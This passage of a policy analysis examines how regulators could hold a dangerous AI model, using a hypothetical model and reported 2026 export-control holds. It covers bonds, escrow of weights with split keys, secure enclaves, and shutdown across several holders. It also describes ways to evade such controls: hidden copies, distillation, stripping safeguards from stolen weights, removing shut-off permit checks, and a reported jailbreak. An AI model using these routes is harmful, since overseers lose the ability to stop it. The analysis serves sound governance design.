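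Bonds work better in shipping. A court can "arrest" a ship to secure a claim, such as an unpaid fuel bill, and the owner can free the ship by posting security. If the parties can't agree on a sum, a US federal court sets one that covers the claim with interest and costs, up to twice the claim or the value of the ship, whichever is lower. The ship can then return to service, and the creditor is no worse off because it only wanted money.

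An authority holding Heron wants to prevent future harm, and money is a poor substitute for that. In 2002, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled on the *Volga*, a Russian fishing vessel that Australia had detained. Australia wanted an extra A$1 million to guarantee that the ship would obey fishing rules after its release. The tribunal refused because the treaty's release bond did not cover future good behaviour. An AI bond would be a guarantee of future good behaviour, so a law that creates one should say so explicitly.

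US Customs has a rule that seems closer to what an AI regulator needs. The agency can release goods before deciding whether they may stay in the country, on a bond that obliges the importer to return them on demand. An importer that doesn't return them can owe their full value, or three times that if they are restricted or prohibited. Once an importer has returned a container of unsafe toys, nobody can buy them.

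This doesn't work for software, because a copied model cannot be brought back. The cloud company in Ohio could return a disk containing Heron's weights and keep a perfect copy, and nothing on the disk would reveal it. If the company stood to gain $50 million from keeping the copy and the chance of finding it were 1%, the bond would have to be $5 billion to deter the company. A duty to stop offering the model as a service is much easier to secure, since the authority can check compliance by trying to use the service.

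### Small developers and very rich ones

A fixed bond would burden small developers most. In the year Texas introduced its bonding rule for oil and gas producers, about 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry, compared with 7% of the largest fifth. Oil & Gas Journal's *TIPRO, Texas Railroad Commission differ on bonding requirements* reports that an association of independent producers had asked for three years to adjust.

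Scaling the bond to the likely gain would help. If a start-up could earn only $2 million by breaking a condition, an $8 million bond would deter it at the same one-in-four chance of detection. Revenue alone would be a poor measure of the likely gain, though. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that revenue-only thresholds in an earlier draft would have exempted a well-funded laboratory that trained frontier models but sold nothing. The July bill also counts spending on AI development, and regulators could set the size of a bond the same way.

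A bond can deter even a very rich company, although the amount may look like a small business expense. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $200 million in about a day and a half, but losing $200 million to gain $50 million is still a bad trade if it is likely to be caught. Rich developers need larger bonds mainly because they have more customers and so more to gain from a breach. The authority should also require Alder to replace any bond money it loses before it can keep offering Heron. Otherwise, a developer that had already lost its bond would have no money at stake to deter another breach.

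### Wrongful forfeiture

An authority might take the money from a developer that had done nothing wrong. This would be unfair, and it would also weaken the incentive to comply. If a compliant developer has a chance *q* of losing its bond by mistake, the condition becomes

(p − q) × B ≥ g

If a developer that breaks the conditions has a 25% chance of losing its bond (p) and one that keeps them has a 5% chance (q), the bond has to rise from $200 million to $250 million, and a developer that keeps every promise still loses $12.5 million on average. If officials are as likely to punish an honest developer as a dishonest one, no bond is large enough to make a developer keep the conditions.

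The ZTE order left forfeiture to the bureau's discretion, which is risky when officials and the company are already on bad terms, as they were in Anthropic's case. A neutral adjudicator, such as a judge advised by a technical expert, should decide instead. The bank can hold the money during the dispute, so the developer can't escape payment by stalling. The forfeited money should go to the Treasury rather than the agency, so officials gain nothing by finding a breach.

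An adjudicator could also prevent excessive bonds. In 2000 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea cut the security required for the release of the *Camouco*, a fishing vessel held by France, from 20 million francs to 8 million. A 1999 convention on ship arrest lets a court require the claimant to post security to cover the owner's losses if the arrest is wrongful. An AI law could similarly make the government pay interest and costs when it wrongly seizes a bond.

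### When should the developer get the money back?

The authority may learn of a breach only after it has returned the money. For example, Alder might weaken Heron's filter in week ten without anyone noticing until an attack six months later. Returning the bond in stages would reduce this problem. Alder could get back $100 million after 90 days, $50 million after six months and the last $50 million after a year, if auditors had found no breach. At 8% a year, this would cost Alder about $8 million instead of $3.9 million.

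The smaller sums would also deter less. With $50 million left and a one-in-four chance of detection, the expected loss from a breach would be $12.5 million, so any breach worth more than that would be profitable. The authority should therefore reduce the bond only as the conditions become less demanding, or after better monitoring has made breaches easier to detect.

Some harms will still appear too late for the bond to cover. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make developers liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after they release a model's weights. Keeping a $200 million bond in place for that long would cost about $80 million, more than the $50 million Alder could gain from the breach. For harms that distant, liability is a cheaper deterrent than a bond, provided the developer can still pay.

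## What would escrow of model weights achieve?

An authority that does not trust a developer with a held model could require it to put the weights in escrow. A third party, called a custodian, would keep a copy and hand it over only when agreed events occurred. Escrow could keep a detained model unused, preserve it as evidence for testing, or ensure that someone can restore it or take it over if the developer fails. People easily confuse these purposes, but escrow is much better at some than at others. The reason is that a developer can deposit one copy and keep another, as Alder could with the hypothetical model Heron:

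| Purpose | What the custodian does | Does it matter if Alder keeps a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Heron unused | Withholds the weights until the hold ends | Yes, because Alder can run its own copy |
| Preserve evidence | Keeps the disputed version unchanged and lets testers run it | No |
| Restore Heron or hand it over | Keeps a working copy and delivers it if Alder fails | No |

### What carries over from software escrow

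Companies have long used escrow for source code. A customer that depends on a supplier's program wants the code in case the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining it, but the supplier wants to keep the code secret. The supplier therefore deposits the code with an agent, under a contract listing the events that entitle the customer to a copy.

A model deposit could use the same kind of neutral agent and list of release events as software escrow. It could also include a duty to update the deposit, since a customer has little use for a model two versions old. But software escrow lets the supplier keep using its own copy, which is fine for a customer who only wants insurance. An authority that wanted Heron switched off would also need the developer to stop using its copy.

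Weights are also less useful on their own than source code. To run Heron, a recipient would need many specialised chips, the software that runs the model and the filters that work alongside it. The fix for Fable 5 was a new filter, so a deposit of the weights alone would not have preserved the difference between the version the Commerce Department put on hold and the one it released. A sealed copy of the whole system from June 12 would have let an independent expert rerun Amazon's technique and measure how much it helped an attacker.

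Some developers already keep old models for later use. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Model deprecations*, the company adds that it hopes to make past models public again at some point. This is not escrow, because Anthropic holds the weights itself. thezvi suggests in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic also arrange for others to preserve the weights if the company ceases to exist, until they are safe to release.

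### Depositing Heron

Suppose the authority holds Heron after the Oslo firm's discovery about water-pump controllers, and Alder agrees to a deposit with five custodians. The deposit could work like this:

1. Alder computes a fingerprint of Heron's files with a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string, typically of 64 characters. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. Alder and the authority both sign the fingerprint.
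2. Testers run the deposited copy and compare its answers with records of Heron's earlier ones. The fingerprint shows only that the files have not changed since the deposit, so without this check Alder could hand in a weaker model.
3. Alder encrypts the files. If Heron has 3 trillion parameters at two bytes each, it fills six terabytes, but the key that unlocks it can be just 32 bytes long. Any secure data centre can store the encrypted files, and the custodians only have to guard the key.
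4. A program splits the key into five shares, one for each custodian. Any three custodians can rebuild the key, but two cannot.
5. Alder and the authority agree on the release events. If the authority lifts the hold, the custodians release the key to Alder. If Alder goes bankrupt, they release it to whoever buys the business, once the authority has approved the buyer.
6. Testers who need Heron apply to the custodians, who record who asked, for what purpose, and what the testers ran.
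7. When the case ends, the custodians return their shares or destroy them. Once three shares are gone, nobody can use the remaining ones to unlock the files, even if an encrypted copy survives on a forgotten disk.

The fingerprint can also help check that customers are using the deposited model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that supplies training data, would have a cloud company compare fingerprints when a developer sets up its service, to confirm that the developer is offering the model it declared. This does not work if the developer runs the model on its own hardware, because no outsider is there to make the comparison.

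The custodians have to decide whether a release event has happened, because encryption cannot determine this. This means deciding whether a court order is genuine and whether it covers the person asking, so they need legal advice as well as secure storage.

### How key splitting works

The cryptographer Adi Shamir devised the standard method of splitting a key, called secret sharing, in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7. Alder chooses a random curve that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as

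y = x² + 2x + 7

and gives each custodian one point on it. The first gets 10 (the height of the curve at x = 1), and the others get 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this type, so any three custodians can work out where it crosses the axis. The first three, for example, can calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two custodians can't do this, because for every possible secret there is a curve of this type through their two points. Real systems use enormous numbers and a kind of clock arithmetic, which ensures that two shares reveal nothing at all about the key.

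Alder could sabotage the deposit by handing out points that do not lie on one curve. Custodians can detect this with verifiable secret sharing, which gives them extra information for checking that their shares fit together. Alder would also know the whole key, because it created the key before splitting it. *HE-OFT* (2026), a method for jointly adapting a model while the data stays encrypted, avoids this by having participants create the key together, each from its own share, so nobody has all of it. They can also convert encrypted data so that only one chosen recipient can read it. Custodians could use similar methods to give a tester access without assembling the key themselves.

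Suppose each custodian has a 5% chance of losing its share to a thief during the deposit, independently of the others. A thief needs at least three shares, and there are ten ways to choose three custodians from five. The chance that the key is exposed is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

With a single custodian it would be 5%. If each custodian instead has a 5% chance of being unavailable when Alder needs the key back, the sum is the same, because three of the five would have to be missing. The others can therefore assemble the key 99.88% of the time. Changing the number of shares required makes one risk smaller and the other larger:

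| Shares needed, out of five | Chance a thief gets the key | Chance nobody can unlock it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

The right number of shares to require depends on the purpose of the deposit. If the deposit is meant to restore a model that hospitals rely on, losing the key would be a disaster, so two or three shares may be enough. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, four would be safer. *HE-OFT* allows any threshold from two upwards, but its test version required every participant, which would be a bad choice for a long deposit.

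These figures depend heavily on the custodians failing independently. An additional 1% chance that one flaw exposes all five shares, perhaps because every custodian uses the same security software, would raise the total risk from 0.12% to about 1.1%. If the custodians always fail together, splitting the key achieves nothing and the risk returns to 5%. Three custodians in one country also amount to a single custodian if that country's government can order all three to hand over their shares.

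Long deposits give thieves more time to collect shares one by one. If each custodian has a 5% chance of losing its share in any one year, the chance that at least three shares have leaked after five years is about 8%. To reduce this risk, the custodians can jointly replace all the shares every year without changing the key, and erase the old ones. A thief cannot combine old shares with new ones, so the five-year risk falls to about 0.6%.

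### The copies outside the deposit

The custodians cannot show that Alder kept no other copy of Heron, however well they guard their shares. The cloud company and the national laboratory also have copies, and checking that other holders have deleted theirs is a separate problem.

Even if Alder deleted every finished copy of Heron, it could rebuild the model because it would still have the training data and code. It would probably also have versions saved during training, and one from near the end might be almost as capable as the final model. An authority could demand that Alder deposit all of this as well, but Alder would then have to hand over much of its research, and its engineers would still remember how they built Heron.

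A secret copy matters less if the authority only wants to close a public service, because the closure is easy to check. Internal use is much harder to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that some checks would miss large private deployments, such as cyberattack operations or unsafe research. To detect these, inspectors would have to monitor the computers as well as the escrowed weights.

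Some proposals address this problem by controlling where the weights can run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the most promising way to monitor every use of a model is to keep its weights at a few watched sites, with security strong enough to stop even the developer from removing them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which the chips encrypt the weights during training. The developer can train and test the model on those chips but cannot use it elsewhere until an oversight body supplies the key.

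Of these ideas, model locking comes closest to keeping a detained model unused, because the developer never has an unlocked copy to hide. But the authority would have to require the special chips before training began, so locking would come too late for Heron. Alder could also keep using a locked model on the approved machines, unless the authority separately limited that use.

### What secure hardware can add

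Splitting the key protects Heron's weights only in storage. A computer must unlock them to run the model, and if it is an ordinary computer, whoever controls it can then copy them. An enclave reduces this risk because it is a sealed-off area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read its contents.

Before releasing the key, custodians can ask for attestation, a machine's signed proof of what it is running. This could show that an enclave has loaded the agreed filter and the weights with the agreed fingerprint. The custodians could then release the key to that enclave alone, and testers could query Heron without being able to copy its weights.

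Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, has tried a version of this with Anthropic. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the trial, which the non-profit OpenMined ran. The enclave held GPT-2, supplied by Anthropic, and the institute's biology questions. It hid the weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic, and the evaluation took under two hours after setup. But the model and the questions were already public, and GPT-2 is small. Its largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters, so a model with 3 trillion would be 2,000 times bigger. The trial showed that the procedure works but not that it can protect a frontier model.

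*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains why that would be difficult. Even the most advanced enclave systems rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. These systems are not designed to survive sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries, such as national intelligence services. No common standard exists for checking attestations from different makers' chips. The chip maker also manages the keys by default, which makes it an extra custodian that nobody chose. If someone forged the chip maker's signature, all five of Heron's custodians might release the key to a fake enclave.

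Gekker and colleagues recommend developing a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the model's computing inside. It would accept only requests to run the model and have no command for copying the weights. Leading firms estimate that developing the tamper resistance needed against state attackers will take 18 months to four years, and the complete device is probably several years from production. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from greater concern about security weaknesses. Independent reviewers checked the paper for that kind of bias.

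Even with a perfect module, attestation would prove what one machine is running, but not that no other machine is running a copy. Distillation, which Gekker and colleagues call an open problem, would also remain possible. Secure hardware is therefore much more useful for letting testers examine a deposited model than for proving that the developer has stopped using it.

### Has any regulator ordered a deposit?

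No regulator appears to have ordered a developer to put a frontier model's weights in escrow. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* gives the terms on which the June hold ended, and they do not include depositing the weights. The US testing framework that Conner described as unpublished could contain rules on custody of weights.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the most explicit proposal for splitting control of a model. It uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Nine countries would found the project and, "if technically feasible", each would hold part of the encrypted weights. Two-thirds of them, or six, would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model. The split is meant to stop the US, which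 would have 52% of the votes, from taking the model for itself.

Forethought calls the note work in progress. One practical weakness is that the US might seize the model while it was in use, because half of the project's computers would be in the US and the model would have to be unlocked to run there. The plan therefore also gives every founding country's leadership access to switches that can shut the computers down. Because unlocking the model takes six countries, any four could keep it locked.

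Some laws and bills would give officials model weights without escrow. The European Commission can already require a copy for testing. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers give the Secretary of Energy their models' weights, code and training data on request. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not provide for a neutral custodian or specify when the department must return or destroy the files. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, would leave large developers to protect their own unpublished weights under minimum standards set by the Commerce Department.

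### Theft and state access

A deposit creates one more copy for someone to steal. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the weights are stolen from Alder's own systems. Adding a single custodian with the same risk raises the overall chance of theft to almost 10%, but adding five custodians with a three-share rule raises it to only about 5.1%. The advantage would shrink if the same five custodians guarded every leading developer's models, because they would attract the best attackers. A theft would also be very hard to reverse. Gekker and colleagues note that a thief with the weights can remove a model's built-in safeguards with fairly little extra training.

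Developers may fear the government more than thieves. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would also require the Energy Department to draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalization, so a developer could see depositing its weights as a first step towards losing the company. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) argues that the US government wants unfettered use of AI for its own purposes, including warfare. Anthropic, which was already suing the government in June, would have had good reason to refuse to put its weights in an escrow that officials could open alone.

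*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) discusses who should hold the identities behind AI agents, and its test for choosing a custodian is also useful for model weights. A state custodian can make sense when the main danger comes from private companies, but not when it comes from the state. If courts cannot restrain the custodian, the paper advises against escrow altogether. It also acknowledges that splitting the key among several parties protects against abuse better than a single state custodian does.

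The parties also have to be independent. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls but let officials listen with legal authorisation. Two agencies would each have held half of every chip's key, but both belonged to the executive branch, so the split would have given little protection against a president who wanted both halves.

### Trade secrets and the choice of custodians

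Custodians who hold only shares of a key learn nothing about how Heron works, so secrets are more likely to leak during testing than in custody. A third party can run the model unencrypted on its own machines, which is simple but requires Alder to trust that party completely. *TRUCE* (2024) compares this arrangement with testing in an enclave, which can hide both the weights and the model's design from the people who supply the test questions.

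Alder could also answer some questions without depositing anything. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a developer publishes a kind of fingerprint of its weights and training data. The developer can then answer an auditor's question and prove mathematically that it calculated the answer from those exact files. The method reveals the model's design but not its weights or data. It would not help if Alder refused to cooperate, deleted the files or went bankrupt, and those risks are good reasons for a deposit.

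Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that it is hard to find a third party that everyone accepts. Cloud companies have the right equipment, but they may be investors, competitors or holders of the same model, as Amazon was in June. Splitting the key makes custodians easier to find, because storing a 32-byte share does not require a data centre. A court, a university or a central bank could hold one.

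The custodians might also face pressure from a government that wants the model. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a different kind of escrow, in which the US would deposit money or other resources as a pledge of restraint in AI development. It warns that a powerful US might take the deposit back, and that the custodian might destroy it on noticing the attempt. Destroying shares of Heron's key would stop a government from seizing the model, but it would also destroy the evidence and the backup unless another copy existed. The rules should therefore specify whether custodians may ever destroy their shares without a court's permission.

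For a hold like the one on Heron, Alder could choose two custodians, the authority two, and a judge the fifth. If each custodian holds one share of the key and any three shares can reconstruct it, neither side's custodians can open the deposit or keep it closed on their own. When the two sides disagree, the judge's custodian decides.

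## How does a hold work when several parties run the same model?

Custodians can guard the copy of Heron that Alder deposits, but the cloud company in Ohio and the national laboratory have their own copies. A hold on running the model fails if either keeps running it. This was mostly not a problem for the June 2026 order because only a few companies ran Fable 5 and they had contracts with Anthropic. A model with 50 holders would be much harder to stop.

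### Who has the weights and who only has access?

A customer who can use the model only through a host loses access when the host closes the service. A party that has the weights must shut the model down itself, so the authority depends on that party's cooperation.

One cloud can offer the same model through a service it runs itself and another that the developer runs. When Fable 5 came out, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered it through two services (AWS, 2026). AWS ran Amazon Bedrock within its own infrastructure, while Anthropic ran the other service, Claude Platform on AWS, which customers paid for through their AWS accounts. On Microsoft's Foundry, Claude models run on Microsoft's computers, but Anthropic processes the data and guarantees the service, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). Customers can't tell from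 the bill who can turn the model off. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* explains that charges for the Bedrock version appear under the model provider's name, although AWS runs the service.

| Party | What it has | What binds it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights | The order | The developer |
| Cloud company with its own service | A running copy | Its contract with the developer, and any order that names it | The cloud company |
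| Selected partner, such as a Glasswing member | Access | Terms of use and any official list | The developer or the cloud company |
| Government agency | Usually access, sometimes a copy on a closed network | Its purchase contract and secrecy rules | The host, or the agency on a closed network |
| Testing institute | Usually access, sometimes the weights | A testing agreement or a law | The developer, unless the institute has a copy |
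| Customer with a tuned version | Access if the version stays on the cloud, weights if it doesn't | Terms of use or a licence | The cloud company or the customer |
| App built on the model | Access | Terms of use | The app's owner or anyone above it in the chain |

Government agencies can belong to either group. AWS now sells Fable 5.1, a later model, through GovCloud, its cloud for US government work, and could close that service. But *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that Anthropic has put models on classified networks since at least June 2024. If a network has no outside connection, someone inside it has to carry out the hold.

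Customers who tune a model do not always hold its weights. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) describe a service in which customers train their own versions of Gemini and run them on Google's computers. Google can switch those versions off, but nobody outside the national laboratory can switch off the laboratory's chemistry version of Heron.

### How the June order reached the hosts

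Lutnick sent his June 12 letter only to Anthropic, which passed the instruction on. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of AWS's status notice, records that Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access "for all users in all regions". This wording suggests that Anthropic could not close Bedrock's service by itself. AWS posted the notice at 9:26 pm Eastern time, about four hours after the letter arrived, but may have cut access earlier.

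GitHub, which offered Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant, suspended the model the same day. GitHub (2026) told users that it was acting on Anthropic's announcement and that the other Claude models still worked. Google Cloud's release notes record Fable 5's arrival on June 9, but the entries up to mid-August mention neither its suspension nor its return. Google may have told customers in some other way, but anyone who relied only on those notes would have learned of the hold when a request failed.

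Federal users appear to have received no separate public notice. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published by a government-technology outlet, reported that Anthropic would disable the models for all customers. Trump had already told agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology. Harris and Cho report that, in the company's lawsuits, one court permanently blocked a key designation of Anthropic as a security risk, while an appeals court upheld another, which lets the Defense Department remove its products. Yet Lutnick's June 26 list of approved Mythos 5 users included federal agencies. An agency with a copy would need to know which of these conflicting instructions to follow.

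Access also returned unevenly. Anthropic had said that cloud platforms would restore the model after its own services did, but the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod found in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that Bedrock was answering some requests by 2:50 am Eastern time on July 1. Its request through a US route succeeded, three attempts through a global route failed, and another AWS interface reported that the model did not exist. The gap between Anthropic's services and the clouds may therefore have been short, at least for some customers. An authority checking a shutdown must also test every route, because a failed request on one is little evidence that the others are closed.

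### Whom should an order name?

Sending one is-informed letter to the developer is fast, but it may not bind the other holders. AWS still had good reasons to comply, because it had a contract with Anthropic and export rules forbid companies from helping with a transfer they know is illegal. The national laboratory might have no contract with Alder, and it could argue that a letter to Alder did not apply to its own chemistry work.

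A better order would name Alder and every known holder, and bind any other holder once it learned of the order. US court injunctions similarly bind both the named party and anyone who knows about the injunction and actively cooperates with that party. Each holder would confirm within a day that it had stopped. The authority should keep the list of holders confidential, because a thief could use it to find the least protected copy.

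The order must also identify the model by more than its commercial name. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to check aliases and fallback rules as well as model names. An alias is a label, such as "newest", that a program uses instead of a fixed model name. The firm in Lyon might therefore be using Heron without the name appearing anywhere in its software.

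### Counting copies

The number of running copies is almost meaningless for a model on a cloud. The Ohio company might run Heron on 40 groups of chips at noon and 15 at midnight, so a report of "40 copies" would be wrong within hours. The company also has the stored files from which it starts the copies, and probably backups.

An authority can more usefully count the organisations that control the weights, the places where they store them, and the people who can unlock them. The cloud company would count as one holder with perhaps three storage sites, however many users it had. The laboratory would count as another holder, even if it ran Heron only once a month.

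The location of a model's weights matters because it can give another country's authorities power over the model. AWS launched Fable 5 in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. By July 1, Classmethod found Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo listed, but no longer Stockholm. A listed region does not prove that the weights are there, since a cloud company can forward requests elsewhere, but the foreign listings make it doubtful that the weights of the leading American models never leave the United States, as Reddie wrote in June. If weights were in Ireland or Japan, authorities there could order the local operator to stop running the model.

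### When are two models the same?

The simplest test compares the files' *fingerprints*. A *descent* test asks whether someone made one model from the other's weights. A *behaviour* test asks whether two models do the same things, especially the thing that caused the hold. The tests give different answers in the cases that matter most:

| Case | Same fingerprint? | Same descent? | Same behaviour? |
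|---|---|---|---|
| Heron with one weight changed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Heron compressed to a quarter of its size | No | Yes | Nearly |
| The laboratory's chemistry version | No | Yes | Partly |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, if the weight files are identical | Yes | No, because their safeguards differ |
| Fable 5 before and after the hold | Yes for the weights, if Anthropic left them alone; no for the whole system | Yes | No, on the jailbreak that Amazon reported |
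| A model distilled from Heron's answers | No | No, since it inherits no weights | Perhaps |
| A rival's model that finds the same flaws | No | No | Yes, on that task |

A fingerprint is easy to compute and exact, but anyone can defeat it by changing one number in the model. Someone who compresses the model also defeats it, even with no bad intent. Storing each of Heron's parameters in half a byte instead of two bytes would cut its files from six terabytes to 1.5. Every file would change, but the compressed model may find nearly as many flaws in water-pump controllers as the original.

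The behaviour test tracks the danger most closely, but it would extend an order against Heron to every model with the same skill. That may be sensible if the authority means to treat equally skilled models alike, but it should then say so and name those models. The result also depends on which questions the testers choose, because two models can perform alike on a hundred pump controllers and differ on everything else.

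Descent is therefore the best default for deciding which copies a hold covers. It includes tuned and compressed versions of Heron but not rival models. However, it depends on records. If a holder hid where a model came from, testers would have to look for statistical similarities between its weights and Heron's. The rule also needs a limit. If the laboratory merged Heron with another model, taking 10% of each final weight from Heron and 90% from the other, the result would descend from Heron but might lack the ability that worried the authority.

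The other two tests can fill these gaps. Fingerprints can identify the exact files a holder has, and behavioural tests can support an exemption. If the laboratory shows that its version no longer finds flaws in controllers, the authority can release that version early. The holder should have to prove this, because it knows what it changed.

The order needs to list safeguards separately from the model's weights. In *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, Zheng (2026) told customers of Vercel, a software company that resells access to many models, that they were getting the same model as in June with updated classifiers. That is accurate if "model" means the weights, but the updated classifiers were the fix for the reported jailbreak. A host that restored the weights with June's classifiers would also have been offering "the same model", and the jailbreak would still have worked on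 it.

### Showing that a copy is gone

No test can prove that a holder has no other copy. The authority can only collect evidence that makes a hidden copy less likely. For the Ohio company it might proceed like this:

1. The company lists every place where it stored Heron, including backups and test machines.
2. It destroys the key to the encrypted files, so that forgotten copies become useless too.
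3. An auditor compares the list with records of large file transfers. A six-terabyte file leaves traces when it moves, though a compressed version leaves fewer.
4. A named executive signs a statement that no copy remains, with a personal penalty for lying.
5. The authority promises a reward and legal protection to employees who report a hidden copy.

These steps work best against carelessness. Someone determined to cheat could save the key, edit the records and keep one disk at home, where attestation would not detect it.

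For a short hold, locking the files and closing the service is enough, and requiring deletion is usually a mistake. Holders would have to get the files again afterwards, and each new transfer would give thieves another chance to steal them. AWS seems to have kept its copy of Fable 5 in June, since Bedrock was serving the model again within hours of the order's withdrawal. Deletion makes more sense when a holder's contract ends or when the authority decides that a model should never return.

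### The weakest holder

A hold can fail because of one holder, however careful the rest are. If each of *N* holders independently fails to comply with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With 50 holders and a 1% chance each, that comes to about 39%.

| Holders | Each fails 0.1% of the time | Each fails 1% of the time | Each fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
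| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 23% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39% | 92% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the total risk below 1% with 50 holders, each could fail only about once in 5,000 holds. Customers who only have access to the model through a host do not count towards *N*, because they lose that access when the host shuts it off. This helps explain why the June hold worked on a service with hundreds of millions of users. If Anthropic and the three cloud companies were the only holders and each had a 1% chance of failing, the total risk was about 4%.

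Some holders are more careful than others. Suppose 49 of them each fail 0.1% of the time and one fails 20% of the time. The chance that at least one fails is about 24%. Making the 49 careful holders perfect would only lower it to 20%, while cutting the careless holder's failure rate to 1% would lower it to below 6%, so an authority with two inspectors should send both to the careless holder.

The formula also assumes that failures are unrelated. If all 50 used the same shutdown software, they might all fail together. The chance of any failure could then be as low as 1%, but a failure would leave every copy running. The formula doesn't measure harm either. Unless someone finds it and steals the model, a forgotten test machine that nobody can reach matters much less than a public service.

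### Who answers for a breach?

Suppose the Ohio company leaves Heron running on a test server for three days after the order, and an attacker uses it. The cloud company has little reason to search its servers if only Alder is liable, and Alder has little reason to choose careful hosts if only the cloud company is liable.

Alder should be responsible for keeping an accurate list of holders and promptly notifying every holder of a hold. Each holder should be responsible for its own copy. A customer who has access to the model but no copy of it should be liable only for deliberate evasion, such as using a false identity to get around a partial hold.

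According to Reddie, many developers argue that compliance duties should focus mainly on users and downstream access, because the technology stays on American servers. That would be a poor rule for a full hold, since users can't close the service, but it makes more sense for a partial hold, because the Lyon firm knows its own staff better than Alder does. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to record when they suspended access and which model they used instead, and those records could settle who was at fault.

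### Services that depend on the model

Copilot stayed available during the June hold because it offered several models. This also helped during an ordinary fault on July 16, when Fable 5 had an elevated error rate for about four and a half hours and users could avoid the errors by choosing another model. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) attributes the fault to a problem at an upstream provider and puts the peak error rate at about 31%.

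The Lyon firm would find this harder if it had tested its tax software only with Heron. A substitute might handle a deduction differently, so the firm would have to check thousands of results before relying on it. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises companies to include the loss of an AI model in their continuity plans. An automatic switch is convenient, but Greenberg Traurig warns that the replacement may need its own review under company policy or industry rules. An automatic switch could also break the hold if it reconnected the software to Heron by another route.

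### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it would improve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Register of holders | The authority knows whom to contact | A stolen register shows where every copy is |
| One responsible party | One call starts the shutdown | The developer gains power over customers and hosts |
| Remote shut-off | Copies stop even if a holder is slow | One fault or attack could stop every copy |
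| Common release terms | Every host applies the same safeguards | Customers lose choice, and hosts share the same mistakes |

A register would need an entry for each new stored copy or derivative of the model, but not for each running instance. Agencies with classified copies would resist joining it. They could register with a cleared official instead, as long as someone had the power to order them to stop using the model.

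Making the developer the responsible party would formalise what happened in June. This works for companies that buy from Anthropic, but a government department may refuse to let a private supplier control software it uses for intelligence work. The developer could also go bankrupt, leaving nobody responsible for coordinating the parties that still hold copies.

Remote shut-off could work by requiring each copy of Heron to receive a new signed permit every day and to stop without one. If the permits caught 90% of failures, independently for each holder, each holder's 1% risk would fall to 0.1%, and the risk across 50 holders would drop from 39% to about 5%. But a holder with unlocked weights could remove the check, so permits would mainly help with holders who delay or forget to stop the model. On a closed network, someone would have to carry the permit in by hand. The permit system would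 also need an emergency backup, because a failure at Alder could otherwise stop Heron in hospitals where the authority did not intend to stop it.

Common release terms already exist in part. Fable 5.1 is a "Covered Model", a category that AWS describes as having the same retention, safety-review and access policies wherever its models are offered. The 30-day retention rule for the original Fable 5 shows how such terms pass from the developer through other companies to their customers. AWS customers had to agree to share their data before they could use the model, and Copilot's business administrators had to enable the model and acknowledge the requirement. AWS warned its customers that the data would leave its security boundary. A hospital might reject the model for that reason alone, so AWS and Anthropic have developed a version of the safeguards that lets eligible customers keep data in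 a cloud environment they control.

### What the 737 MAX shows about several authorities

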